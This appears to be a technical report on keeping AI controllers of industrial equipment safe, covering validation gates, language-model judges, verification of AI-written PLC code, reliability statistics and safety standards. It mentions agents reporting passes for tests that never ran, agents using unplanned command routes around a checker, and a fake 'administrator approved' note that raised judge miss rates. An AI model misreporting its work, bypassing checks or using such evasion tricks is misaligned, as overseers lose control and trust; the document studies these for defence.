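The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios. GPT-5 nano appears twice because the team tested it with two schedules. In the first, the agent could act every five minutes while the fault lasted. In the second, it acted once per fault, then again only after a new top-priority alarm or pump failure.

| Model | No validation | Judge | Digital twin | T0–T3 | T0–T4 |
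|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

On the second schedule, the three stronger models had five to eight stops with validation and seven without it, compared with 18 when there was no agent. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from having an agent rather than from validation. Each figure comes from a single run per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops could be chance.

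Validation made more difference when GPT-5 nano could act repeatedly. In that case, the digital twin and the gates reduced its stops from nine to five or six. This may be because more decisions give an agent more chances to do harm, but the two schedules also differed in how the system diagnosed faults and explained rejections.

Llama 3.2 3B, the weakest model, improved the most, going from 13 stops to seven with gates T0 to T3. In the four scenarios where a single pump failed, the model did nothing without validation, but with the gates it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes, so blocking harmful commands can't explain the whole improvement. Having to fill in a structured record and getting specific feedback on it may have led the model to act. The gated configurations also used a language model for planning, so the experiment can't separate the effect of planning from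 that of the record and feedback.

In four scenarios, all involving a loss of condenser cooling, no single action that the team evaluated could keep the plant within its limits. The right decision was to call for help or shut down in a controlled way. A combination of actions might have worked, but the team didn't test any combinations in this analysis.

The gates can reject only what their rules describe. When a test program submitted proposals designed to be inadmissible, the gates blocked them in 12 of 20 cases. They stopped every attempt to bypass a safety function.

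The digital twin had an unrealistic advantage because it was an exact copy of the simulated plant, including any active faults. A real twin has to estimate the plant's state from sensors and uses an imperfect model. The delivery robot described earlier strayed up to 11.4 metres from its path after passing every simulation, which shows how much an imperfect model can matter.

The simulation also paused while the agent computed each decision. With Qwen3 8B and all five gates, a decision took 398 seconds on average. If the pump that returns liquid to the column fails, the plant stops after about 414 seconds, so such a delay would leave almost no time to detect the fault and start the standby pump. GPT-5 nano needed 28 seconds with gates T0 to T3. On a real plant, the PLC would also have to reject commands that had become outdated during the wait.

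All four models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. A stronger model would probably make fewer obvious mistakes, such as draining a leaking drum, leaving the validators less to correct. It is unclear whether its remaining mistakes would be easier or harder to catch. In a smaller experiment, GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini received extra descriptions of the plant, but in several trials they still proposed sending more liquid back to the column while the drum was running empty.

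### A second model as judge

A language-model judge may be useful because it can use context that no rule covers. *PromptShield Home* (2026) contains pairs of home scenes that look similar but need different responses, such as a fall and a yoga pose, or a command and someone talking to themselves. A rule based on a motion sensor can't tell a fall from a yoga pose, but a model given the video might. On the tank, a judge could flag heating as unsafe because a camera shows someone leaning over the open lid. These are good reasons to try a judge, but this pilot has only 19 scenarios, too few to show how reliable one would be.

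The main objection to using a second model as a judge is that it may make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose an agent proposes a harmful command once in 100 decisions, and the judge misses one harmful command in ten. If their errors are independent, one harmful command gets through in every 1,000 decisions. If both models misread the plant in the same way, the judge approves every harmful command and the rate stays at one in 100.

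Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this overlap for ten language-model judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. If all pairs have the same correlation ρ, n judges provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For ten judges this is 10/2.89, or about 3.5. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the formula never exceeds 1/0.21, or about 4.8.

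Choosing better models may not help either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. Neither paper studied plant control, but both give a reason to choose a judge from a different developer.

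Vyas and Mercangöz used the same model as agent and judge, which is the least favourable arrangement. The judge increased stops from 13 to 15 for Llama 3.2 3B and from 9 to 11 for GPT-5 nano with repeated decisions. On the other schedule, it reduced GPT-5 nano's stops from 7 to 6 and made no difference for the other two models. In the runs with repeated decisions, it approved some proposals that led to a shutdown and rejected others that could have helped. These results are good evidence against letting a small model check itself, but little evidence about how well a strong, separate judge would work.

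A judge is best used after the deterministic checks have passed, with its objection treated as an extra reason to pause and ask a person. Its approval should never override a failed check, and a stop command shouldn't wait for its verdict. CISA's guidance likewise advises against using language models to make safety decisions. Even a veto can do harm where inaction is dangerous, since pipes may burst if the judge wrongly blocks heating in the freezing shed.

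### When the agent writes the control program

Checking generated PLC code is a different task because engineers have time to examine a program before loading it. Most of this research uses Structured Text, a standard PLC programming language.

Compiling a program catches errors in syntax, data types and connections to the rest of the project, but it doesn't check whether the program behaves as intended. For example, an agent might write two statements for the tank. The first sets the heater to zero above 80.5 °C, and the second copies the learned component's command to the heater. The program compiles, but the second statement overwrites the zero set by the first, so the interlock has no effect.

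A model checker can find this fault by searching all possible inputs for one that breaks the rule "above 80.5 °C the heater is off". An engineer can also find it by running a test copy of the program, forcing the temperature reading to 86 °C and watching the heater output. The model checker covers every case in its model, while testing covers only the chosen inputs. However, testing works on any program that runs, including those the model checker may not support.

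In *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent reviews its code against the requirements, compiles it within the existing project, and runs a test copy with injected inputs. Any edit invalidates all earlier results, and the checks start again. The software also compares each claimed pass with its own log, so the agent can't report a pass for a test that never ran.

In one example, a controller's output had to be 500 when the flow was low and 2,500 when the flow transmitter failed, with the transmitter failure taking priority. The agent's first version compiled but used 2,500 in both cases. When the test forced a low flow, the output was wrong, so the agent corrected the program and repeated the checks.

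The team tested the system with seven language models. On 117 small tasks, 72.6% of its programs passed a separate formal check, compared with 63.9% for the best earlier system. A pass required only 80% of a program's properties to hold, so a program with five properties could pass with one broken or unproven. This threshold is reasonable for comparing systems but not for accepting a safety program, because the broken or unproven property might be the interlock.

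On 65 tasks within larger projects, the average score for matching the correct outputs was 52.2 out of 100, compared with 31.4 for the best earlier system. For one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, adding the review raised the score from 23.1 to 30.3, then adding compilation raised it to 43.7 and adding injected inputs raised it to 54.1. Part of this gain came from more programs running. About 70% of the remaining wrong values occurred in tests where an input was beyond its normal limits, which is when safety logic has to work.

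Among 1,293 generated programs, 32 contained a standard timer, and the model checker could neither prove nor disprove any of their 174 properties. This is a serious gap because control programs often use timers, for example to switch off a heater when no new command arrives. For such programs, engineers need a different checker or thorough tests with injected inputs.

Tests can also miss an error if they check at the wrong time. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, compared generated programs with correct ones after every scan. Across eight models and several generation methods, 84.0% of the programs compiled but only 72.1% behaved correctly. One program that had to shift four stored bits by one place updated them in the wrong order, so the new value overwrote all four. A reset two scans later hid the mistake. In a set of 157 faulty programs, checking only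 every fifth scan missed 34, and checking only the last scan missed 98.

A wrong output that lasts one scan hardly warms a tank, but it could start a press while someone's hand is inside. The tests therefore have to match the speed of the equipment.

Chen and colleagues also built CycleGen, a generator that writes several versions of a program, repairs compilation errors, and chooses a version using tests that a model wrote separately beforehand. CycleGen raised the share of correct programs from 74.6% to 83.3%. The tests help, but because a language model wrote them, they can contain the same misunderstanding as the code.

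*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of this. A machine had to hand a workpiece to a receiver. The generated program waited for confirmation that the receiver had the workpiece before releasing it, but the confirmation could come only after the release, so the machine would have waited forever. The program passed its formal checks because the same system had generated the properties, and they contained the same mistake.

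The benchmark runs each program against a simulated plant, in which grippers take time to close and sensors respond to what happens in the plant. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of easy cases but only 24.5% of hard ones, where independent jobs share equipment. Among its programs that passed a basic check of format and connections, 37% of cases still ended in a failed task or a safety violation.

Kim and colleagues found that four systems that generate and verify code, including a version of SemaPLC, brought no consistent improvement over GPT-5.5 alone, and the SemaPLC version did worse on the hard tasks. This seems to contradict the results of Tu and colleagues, but the strength of the model may explain part of the difference. In Tu and colleagues' project tests, SemaPLC's lead over the best earlier system averaged 20.8 points across the seven models but was only 1.8 points with GPT-5.5. Kim and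 colleagues also had to adapt the systems to their benchmark and limit the systems' computing budgets.

The robot maker KUKA uses SemaPLC in its engineering software, and according to internal project reports, it cuts PLC development time by 45% on average. This is the company's own figure for speed and doesn't measure safety. Plants that want this saving should have someone other than the agent write the safety properties from the hazard analysis, and test the program on the real equipment before use. The tank's interlock should stay in its separate logic unit, which the agent can't reprogram.

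## What a deterministic check can guarantee about a probabilistic component

The tank's interlock always responds to the same reading in the same way, while the learned component it guards is only probably right. There are several ways to quantify "probably right", and plant operators who confuse them can believe they have a guarantee when they don't.

### Scores, rates, bounds and proofs

| Kind of statement | Example for the tank | What it depends on |
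|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | The network gives its choice of 6 kW a score of 0.98 | The network's own calculation |
| Measured error rate | 10 of 10,000 test decisions were wrong, or 0.1% | Which tests the engineers ran |
| Statistical bound | With 95% confidence, the true error rate is below 0.17% | The tests being a random sample of real operation |
| Proof | No sequence of commands takes the tank past 90 °C | The model of the tank and the interlock |

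A confidence score is one of the network's outputs. Unless engineers have compared scores with outcomes, a score of 0.98 doesn't mean that 98% of choices with that score are right. The pedestrian detector that Yang and Wang tested was confident even when it labelled a person as a statue.

A measured error rate comes from one set of tests, and another set would give a slightly different rate. The statistical upper bound allows for this variation. "95% confidence" means that if the tests were repeated many times with new samples, at least 95% of the bounds calculated this way would lie above the true rate. A proof covers every case in the model, however rare, so it involves no error rate.

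Small error rates matter because connected devices make many decisions. A component that makes one decision a minute with 99.9% accuracy is wrong about 1.4 times a day. If each decision carries a one-in-a-million risk of an accident, the expected number of accidents over a year's 525,600 decisions is about 0.53. The chance of at least one accident is at most 53%, however the decisions influence each other, and about 41% (1 − e^(−0.53)) if they are independent.

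### What testing can show

A component with failure rate p has a (1 − p)^N chance of passing N tests without a failure. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, so after N tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/N. The same formula gives an hourly rate if N is the number of operating hours. SIL 3 requires fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, and showing this takes about 30 million failure-free hours, or 3,400 years. A thousand identical tanks could do it in about three and a half years, but only if nobody retrained the component during that time.

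Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar result by asking what a tester should believe about the future. For a tester with no earlier knowledge of the software, the chance of a further t hours without failure after t₀ failure-free hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After one failure-free year, there is an even chance of a failure within the next year, and only a 1 in 11 chance of ten more years without one. A tester can justify a much stronger claim only by starting with a strong prior belief in the system's reliability. In one example, a tester who runs the system for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a median of a million hours to the next failure must already believe in roughly that figure before testing.

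A supplier's good record adds only limited assurance. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successful controllers, the expected chance that the eleventh succeeds is therefore 11/12.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated test times for aircraft software that may fail on one ten-hour flight in a billion. The expected wait for a failure is about 1.14 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000. They also examined models that predict reliability from the bugs found so far. By one model's estimate, 23 bugs had to be removed from one program, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini point out that repair also creates new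 doubt, because a fix can introduce a new fault. Retraining a network raises the same doubt on a larger scale, since it can change every weight.

Slow systems are a partial exception, because a computer can simulate them much faster than they run. The tank makes 1.8 billion decisions in 30 million hours. Simulating them at a tenth of a second each would take 5.7 years on one processor, or three weeks on 100. However, the resulting bound would apply only to the simulated tank. It would account for leaks, stuck thermometers and hot inflow only if someone had programmed them into the simulation at realistic rates. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 acknowledges that very high reliability is generally difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing.

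### Later Bayesian replies

Bayesian statisticians combine test results with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what an assessor believed before the tests. A good prior can shorten testing, but one based on wishful thinking can produce almost any answer. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) presents a method in which assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, such as the probability that the failure rate lies in each of three ranges. The method then finds the least favourable prior that fits those beliefs.

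This caution requires many more tests. The table gives the number needed, under two priors, to claim a 99% chance that the software will handle the next 46 demands correctly. The first prior treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The second is the most pessimistic prior that assigns the same probabilities as the first to three ranges of failure rates.

| Failures seen | Tests needed, uniform prior | Tests needed, worst-case prior |
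|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

With vaguer beliefs, a single failure can be enough to rule out the claim permanently, however many successes follow it.

Repeated tests may also be weaker evidence than their number suggests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops the usual assumption that tests are independent. A long run of successes could then mean either that the software is reliable or that the tests keep repeating one easy case. Under the most cautious reading, more successes can eventually reduce confidence in the software.

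The results are much better for software that may be fault-free. More failure-free testing can't undermine confidence in such software, even if the tests are correlated. Salako and Muhammad's formulas also show that if an assessor has good grounds for a 90% belief that an interlock is fault-free, and no test contradicts that belief, the worst-case chance that the interlock never fails is at least 90%, however long it runs. That belief is reasonable for an interlock made of one comparison and one switch, but nobody can hold it about a network with a known error rate.

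### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into a margin with a stated error rate, without any knowledge of how the model works. Suppose a network predicts the tank's temperature ten minutes ahead. Engineers record 99 calibration runs that played no part in training, and score each by how far the prediction was off. For a 5% error rate, they choose the score with rank

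(99 + 1) × (1 − 0.05) = 95

counting from the smallest. If the 95th smallest error is 1.8 °C, the network's next prediction will be within 1.8 °C with a probability of at least 95%. A check could then reject any command for which the predicted temperature is above 88.2 °C.

This is because the new run's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, provided the new run is the same kind of run as the 99 old ones. It therefore falls in one of the first 95 places 95% of the time.

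This argument fails if new cases don't resemble the old ones. If someone moves the tank to a freezing shed, for example, the new errors may all be larger than the old ones. Even without such a change, 95% is an average over all runs, and the other 5% may be the runs in which the tank is close to its limit.

Conformal prediction also needs large samples to guarantee low error rates. With 99 runs, an error rate of 0.1% would require the 100th-ranked run, which doesn't exist, so engineers need at least 999 runs. For an error rate of one in a million, they need at least 999,999. The method suits early warnings and planning margins, where an occasional error does little harm.

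### Shields with a probability attached

An ordinary shield needs known limits on what the plant can do. When these are unknown, a probabilistic shield can estimate the danger from data. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for a set of states from which some choice of actions keeps the system in the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. A second number, η, is the confidence that this guarantee, which is calculated from the data, is correct.

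Suppose a shield guarantees that the tank stays safe for 60 one-minute steps with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε = 0.001. Repeating the guarantee every hour gives a probability of at least 0.999²⁴, or 97.6%, for a safe day, but only about 0.02% for a safe year. These are lower bounds, so the tank's actual probability of staying safe may be far higher.

The certificate also requires that the probabilities of the next state be a linear function of known features of the state and action, and that each stage of the calculation use separate data. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that the certificate doesn't automatically cover a shield that keeps updating itself from the same data. Feng and colleagues confine the uncertainty to a smaller part of the problem in their train example, where only the estimate of brake strength is statistical.

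### What a gate can enforce on an agent

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, July 2026) presents a theory of gates that allow, block or replace each action of a tool-using language-model agent before the action takes effect. Such a gate can enforce a rule exactly, without ever blocking a permitted action, only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can tell from the history whether the next action would break it.

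A daily limit on payments to each recipient meets both conditions, because the gate can keep a running total. The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" doesn't, because the gate can't take back a payment that the agent never confirms, and blocking the payment would also stop an agent that was going to confirm it.

The result assumes that the gate knows the facts that the rule depends on. A program can add up payments without error, but only a fallible judge can decide whether an email contains personal data. A gate that relies on such a judge has to trade missed violations against blocked harmless actions. Ray shows that the available information limits how good this trade-off can be, and that no combination of judges using the same information can beat that limit. Improving on it requires new information, such as readings from a second sensor.

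Conformal calibration can limit the rate of missed violations, but sometimes only by blocking everything. Ray tested 23 judges on 97 ordinary instructions and 35 malicious ones. When the target was to miss at most 5% of malicious instructions, the calibrated gate blocked every instruction with all 23 judges. A 5% target needs at least 19 malicious instructions for calibration, and each calibration used only half of the 35, which is enough to explain the result. With a 10% target, one judge, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of the malicious instructions and blocked 78% of the ordinary ones.

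Attackers can also invalidate the calibration. Adding a short note that an administrator had already approved the request raised the miss rates of eight of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. A heater limit doesn't have this weakness because wording can't change whether 10 is greater than 7.3.

Blocking also changes what an agent does next, so tests on recorded actions can't predict how a gate will perform. In 949 live runs, a gate with a small judge reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4 by blocking 78% of the agent's calls, but the share of completed tasks also fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. When Ray compared 389 tasks with and without this gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without it, but five only with it.

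### The argument in five premises

For equipment with a measurable hazard, engineers can argue for a much stronger conclusion than any of these statistical methods gives:

1. The rule covers the hazard.
2. The checker sees the true state of the equipment.
3. Every command passes through the checker.
4. A safe action exists and takes effect in time.
5. The checker is correct and fails independently of the AI.

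Therefore the device is safe from that hazard, whatever the AI proposes.

The argument does not assume that the AI is accurate, so nobody has to test the AI for 3,400 years. It requires evidence about a thermometer, a contactor and a few lines of logic instead, which is far easier to get. But the conclusion can be no more certain than its weakest premise, and each premise is open to a serious objection.

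### Does the rule cover the hazard?

People write rules for the hazards they have thought of, and even those rules can specify the wrong condition. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) discusses an Airbus A340 flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two of the aircraft's four engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel transfers, and the one in charge could no longer send commands to the pumps. A separate device detected the low fuel level, but the aircraft was designed to ignore its warning unless both fuel computers had failed.

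Littlewood and Rushby propose taking the rules from the safety case, the structured argument that the whole system is safe, rather than from the specification of each part. A rule about how fuel should be distributed among the tanks would have raised the alarm much earlier. For the heated tank, a vapour detector that cuts the power would respond to the hazard more directly than a temperature limit. It would also cut the power if the wrong liquid were delivered and gave off vapour at 70 °C.

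A learned component can make gaps in the rules more dangerous, because it may find advantageous operating conditions that no ordinary controller ever used. No method can show that a list of hazards is complete, so a check can show only that the plant is safe from the hazards on the list. Engineers should review the list whenever the component starts to operate the plant in a new way.

### Does the checker see the true state?

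Even a perfect interlock cannot prevent overheating if its thermometer is stuck at 60 °C. For simple quantities, a good solution is to install a second sensor of a different type and switch the heater off when the two disagree. This causes some unnecessary stops but makes most sensor faults safe.

The reply is weaker when the checker has to infer the state from indirect signs. On American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997, a monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data, but the Airbus A300 was stalling repeatedly and really was rolling that fast. The monitor, working as specified, triggered an automatic reset that blanked the pilots' main instrument displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that the match between a measured sign and the event behind it varies from case to case, so engineers can estimate how reliable it is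 but can't call it perfect.

This problem is most severe with learned sensors. Suppose the tank has a motorised stirrer and the rule "the stirrer runs only when no person is reaching into the tank". A camera and a neural network report whether anyone is there. The PLC has access only to that report, so the rule it can evaluate is "the stirrer runs only when the network reports no person present". A proof of the PLC's program covers this second rule, but the stirrer can still injure someone if the network fails to detect them.

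The rule is then no more reliable than the network. If people reach into the tank ten times a day and the network misses one visit in 1,000, an AI that runs the stirrer constantly will run it with someone's arm inside about once every 100 days. Showing that the miss rate is this low takes about 3,000 separate visits without a miss, with realistic lighting, clothing and postures.

Taking more pictures helps less than it would if errors were independent, because steam on the lens or an unusual posture affects every picture. With independent errors, the chance of missing a person in ten pictures in a row would be 0.001¹⁰, or 10⁻³⁰. For the same reason, 3,000 pictures of one person provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent tests.

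It is usually better to replace the question with one that a simple sensor can answer. A switch on the lid can enforce "the stirrer stops whenever the lid is open". This rule is stricter because it also stops the stirrer when nobody is near, but it involves no neural network. The camera can still be useful if it can stop the stirrer but not start it. The lid switch then still protects anyone the camera misses, although false detections will cause extra stops.

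Some devices have no equivalent of a lid. If a mobile robot must treat people differently from boxes and only a learned detector can tell them apart, the five premises don't give a deterministic guarantee. The designers then have to rely on a statistical bound for the detector or use a rule that treats people and boxes the same, such as stopping for any obstacle.

### Can a command go around the checker?

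Connected equipment often accepts commands through more than one route. Commands from a maintenance login, a manual override or a second cloud service may reach the heater without passing the check. A language-model agent with broad network access might use such a route even if nobody planned for it to.

The check should therefore sit at a point that every route has to cross. All the heater's electricity flows through the contactor in its power supply, so an interlock that opens this contactor cuts the power regardless of where a command came from, even if the designers didn't know about the source. Checks at a gateway can't guarantee this, because their coverage depends on a complete and current list of connections.

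A series of commands can also do what the checker would forbid in one step. If a cleaning tank may use at most 20 kWh a day, a checker that looks at each command separately will keep allowing 10 kW. The checker can prevent this by keeping a running total of what it has allowed, as with Ray's payment limit.

### Is there a safe action in time?

Some equipment has no safe state within reach. Switching off a drone in flight doesn't make it safe, and in four of the chemical plant's scenarios no single action could prevent a shutdown. A correct intervention can also come too late because of delayed effects or old data.

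This objection is decisive against a checker that acts only after a problem appears, but not against one that keeps the device inside an invariant set, where a safe action is always available. Engineers can prove in advance that such an action will always exist, as they did for the tank with the delayed heater. When they can't, they should restrict the AI to giving advice or to a smaller operating range.

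The proof still assumes a limit on disturbances. If hot inflow adds two degrees in a minute instead of half a degree, full power can take the tank from 80.5 to 91.45 °C. The chance of such an inflow is part of the tank's risk, but the proof doesn't include it. Engineers can measure disturbances over a long period and add a margin, but that evidence is again statistical.

Intervention also carries risk. Littlewood and Rushby calculate the total risk as the rate of missed failures times the harm they cause, plus the rate of false alarms times the harm those cause. A false trip on the tank leaves a batch cold, so engineers can set the threshold cautiously. On Flight 903, a false alarm left the pilots without their instruments, and Littlewood and Rushby doubt that this kind of monitor was suitable there.

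### Faults that the AI and the checker share

Suppose the AI makes one dangerous proposal a day and the checker misses one in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous command gets through about once in 1,000 days.

Now suppose that a faulty shared sensor lies behind 10% of the dangerous proposals and also blinds the checker. The number that gets through each day is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.1009

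or one about every ten days. Improving the checker so that it misses only one in a million makes almost no difference, because nearly all the failures come from the first term. Giving the checker its own sensor helps far more. If this reduces the shared cause to one proposal in 1,000, a dangerous command gets through about every 500 days.

Building components separately doesn't guarantee that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe the best-known experiment, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) illustrates the effect with a group of three components, at least two of which must succeed. The group's failure rate is 33.8% if the components fail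 independently and about 37% given the overlap measured between pairs.

Testing can't establish whether program versions fail independently when the system must be very reliable. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, three versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, so joint failures would be extremely rare if the versions were independent. If joint failures actually occur once in ten million hours, the system fails over 300 times as often as calculated, but a 100-year test would probably reveal no joint failures.

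A very simple checker offers a way out. Littlewood and Rushby developed the idea from the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Its main part has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody expected to show that it was free of faults. The backup is hard-wired and so simple that it might be. For a complex system under such a monitor, they prove the bound

rate of undetected failures ≤ M + F × P

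where M is the rate of failures from shared parts, F is the rate of the complex system's other failures, and P is the probability that the monitor contains any fault that could make it miss a failure.

Multiplying F by P is legitimate here because whether the monitor has a design fault doesn't depend on whether a particular proposal is bad. By contrast, two complex systems may fail at the same time because conditions are difficult for both.

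With P = 0.001, the arithmetic looks the same as for a checker that misses one proposal in 1,000, but here there is a 99.9% chance that the monitor catches every dangerous proposal, apart from those with a shared cause. In the remaining 0.1% of cases, the formula treats it as catching none. The plant's operators therefore won't necessarily get a warning in the form of an occasional miss.

M still sets a lower limit on the total risk. In British civil nuclear power, the recommended limit on claims for common-cause faults is 10⁻⁵ per demand. Such limits reflect the view that some doubt about requirements and shared parts always remains.

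### Verifying the checker

The checker is also a program, and its author can make mistakes. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no problem for which proofs already did.

Anthropic (October 2026), in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, argues that language models make formal verification practical for much more software than before. A model can write an invalid proof, but a small deterministic program can check every step and reject it.

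The tank's interlock needs a proof that its output is "off" whenever the reading exceeds 80.5 °C. Proving this for such a short program takes little work, so effort is a poor reason to omit it. Someone other than the model still has to write the property to be proved, because a valid proof of "off above 90 °C" would certify the wrong interlock.

A proof still concerns a formal description and not the product itself, which is Littlewood and Strigini's more basic reservation. The code may be correct even though the contactor's metal contacts have welded together. A technician therefore has to regularly warm the interlock's thermometer past 80.5 °C and confirm with a meter that the heater loses power.

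## What industrial safety standards require

A proof of the interlock's program and a regular test with a meter may satisfy the engineers who run the tank. People who work near it have to rely on the engineers' judgement, so functional safety standards specify what the engineers must do and what evidence they must show an independent assessor. According to a presentation from ISA (2024), a society of automation engineers, the main standards are IEC 61508 for companies that develop safety products, IEC 61511 for process plants, and IEC 62061 or ISO 13849 for machinery manufacturers.

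### Random faults and design faults

IEC 61508 sets numerical targets for random hardware failures and prescribes methods to guard against design mistakes. Engineers know how often contactors weld shut, so they can calculate whether a safety function meets the target for its safety integrity level (SIL). But component failure rates don't account for design mistakes, such as an interlock set to trip at 90 °C instead of 80.5 °C.

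Even for hardware, the calculation isn't enough. Lundteigen, in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, compares the extra rules to brake pads, because optimistic failure rates can make too simple a design look adequate. The rules limit the SIL that a given number of devices can support. The limit depends on whether a device is simple and predictable (type A) or complex (type B, which includes most controllers and smart sensors). It also depends on the safe failure fraction:

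(safe failures + dangerous failures detected in time) / all failures

| Device | Safe failure fraction | One device | Two, either of which can trip | Three, any of which can trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 60–90% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| Type B | 60–90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| Type B | 90–99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |

The standard's tables grade each technique for dealing with design mistakes at each SIL. A team has to justify leaving out a "highly recommended" technique or using a "not recommended" one.

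A trained network fits neither approach well. Its errors resemble design mistakes more than wear, so a failure rate per hour of operation doesn't describe them. The methods prescribed for design mistakes are also a poor fit, because they compare a specification, a design and code with one another, and a network's behaviour comes from data.

Engineers usually describe a network's errors with statistics, as if they were random. The most detailed guidance on this is ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces unchanged. It accepts a confidence interval for a network's largest error, but only for inputs distributed like the test data, and notes that this gives no hard upper bound. The chip that runs the network is easier to assess because it has ordinary failure rates.

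### AI and formal methods in the 2010 edition

The current edition of IEC 61508 mentions AI in one line of its software tables. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post for engineers from the chipmaker Analog Devices, that line advises against AI above SIL 1 and gives no advice either way at SIL 1. A team may still use a technique that is "not recommended" if it can justify the choice.

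The line is also narrower than that reading suggests. Its full title is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", and it belongs to the table on software architecture, so it concerns programs that use AI to correct faults and doesn't mention a network that decides when to open a contactor. According to Part 7 of the standard, AI can efficiently support supervision in a separate, differently designed channel. A team that wants to use a neural network in a safety function therefore has no dedicated rules, only the general requirements for all safety software, several of which a network can't meet.

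Formal methods have a clearer place in the software tables:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal methods for writing the safety requirements | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Formal verification of software modules | No recommendation | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended |
| Formal proof during software verification | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |

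A team can replace a "recommended" technique with a comparable one without giving a reason. An assessor therefore can't insist on a proof for a SIL 2 interlock, although one would strengthen the case for it. In 2024 IEC added a technical specification, TS 61508-3-2, on using mathematics and logic to establish exact properties of software. Teams that do offer a proof can use it as a recognized framework for presenting their proof.

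TR 5469 considers how each technique in the software tables applies to AI. Coding standards suit the libraries that run a network, but are very difficult to apply to the network itself. Some formal verification is possible, but hardly for a whole AI system. Tracing requirements is hard when the goal is something like "detect all pedestrians", because nobody can list every case, such as a person in a wheelchair.

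### Three classes and six usage levels

TR 5469 classifies AI by how well engineers can assess it. Existing safety standards are enough to develop and review class I technology. For class II, existing standards cover only part of the work, but additional methods can cover the rest. For class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough.

One system can contain parts from several classes, and the report doesn't assign each kind of model to a fixed class. The C++ libraries used to run a neural network can be class I while the trained model is class II or III. On the tank, a straight line fitted to temperature data would probably be class I. A small network with one input and a provable limit on its output could be class II, and a language-model agent would be class III.

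The report also grades what the AI does:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in the safety system and can make its decisions | A network decides when to open the contactor |
| A2 | Works in the safety system but can't make its decisions | A network checks the interlock's thermometer for drift |
| B1 | Helps develop a safety function, with automated decisions possible | A language model writes the interlock's program |
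| B2 | Helps develop a safety function, without automated decisions | A language model suggests test cases for an engineer to review |
| C | Stays outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | An AI setpoint controller changes how often the interlock has to act |
| D | Stays outside and can't affect it | A network forecasts the electricity bill |

At level D, a plant can use AI of any class and let it keep learning during operation. At levels A1 to C, the report's example scheme allows only AI that finished learning before operation, and it offers no adequate method for class III.

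A language-model agent that only chooses the tank's setpoint is outside the safety function, but at level C it can still place more demands on the interlock, and the scheme has no method for class III at that level. More testing wouldn't solve this, so the engineers have to restrict the agent's influence until it reaches level D, which requires what the report calls sufficient segregation and behaviour control.

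For class II, developers work through three stages: acquiring data, learning from it, and producing outputs. At each stage they choose the properties they need, the methods that should achieve them, and criteria for accepting the result. For example, if a network estimates the temperature in the tank, the data criterion could be that the recordings cover every fill level in steps of 10%.

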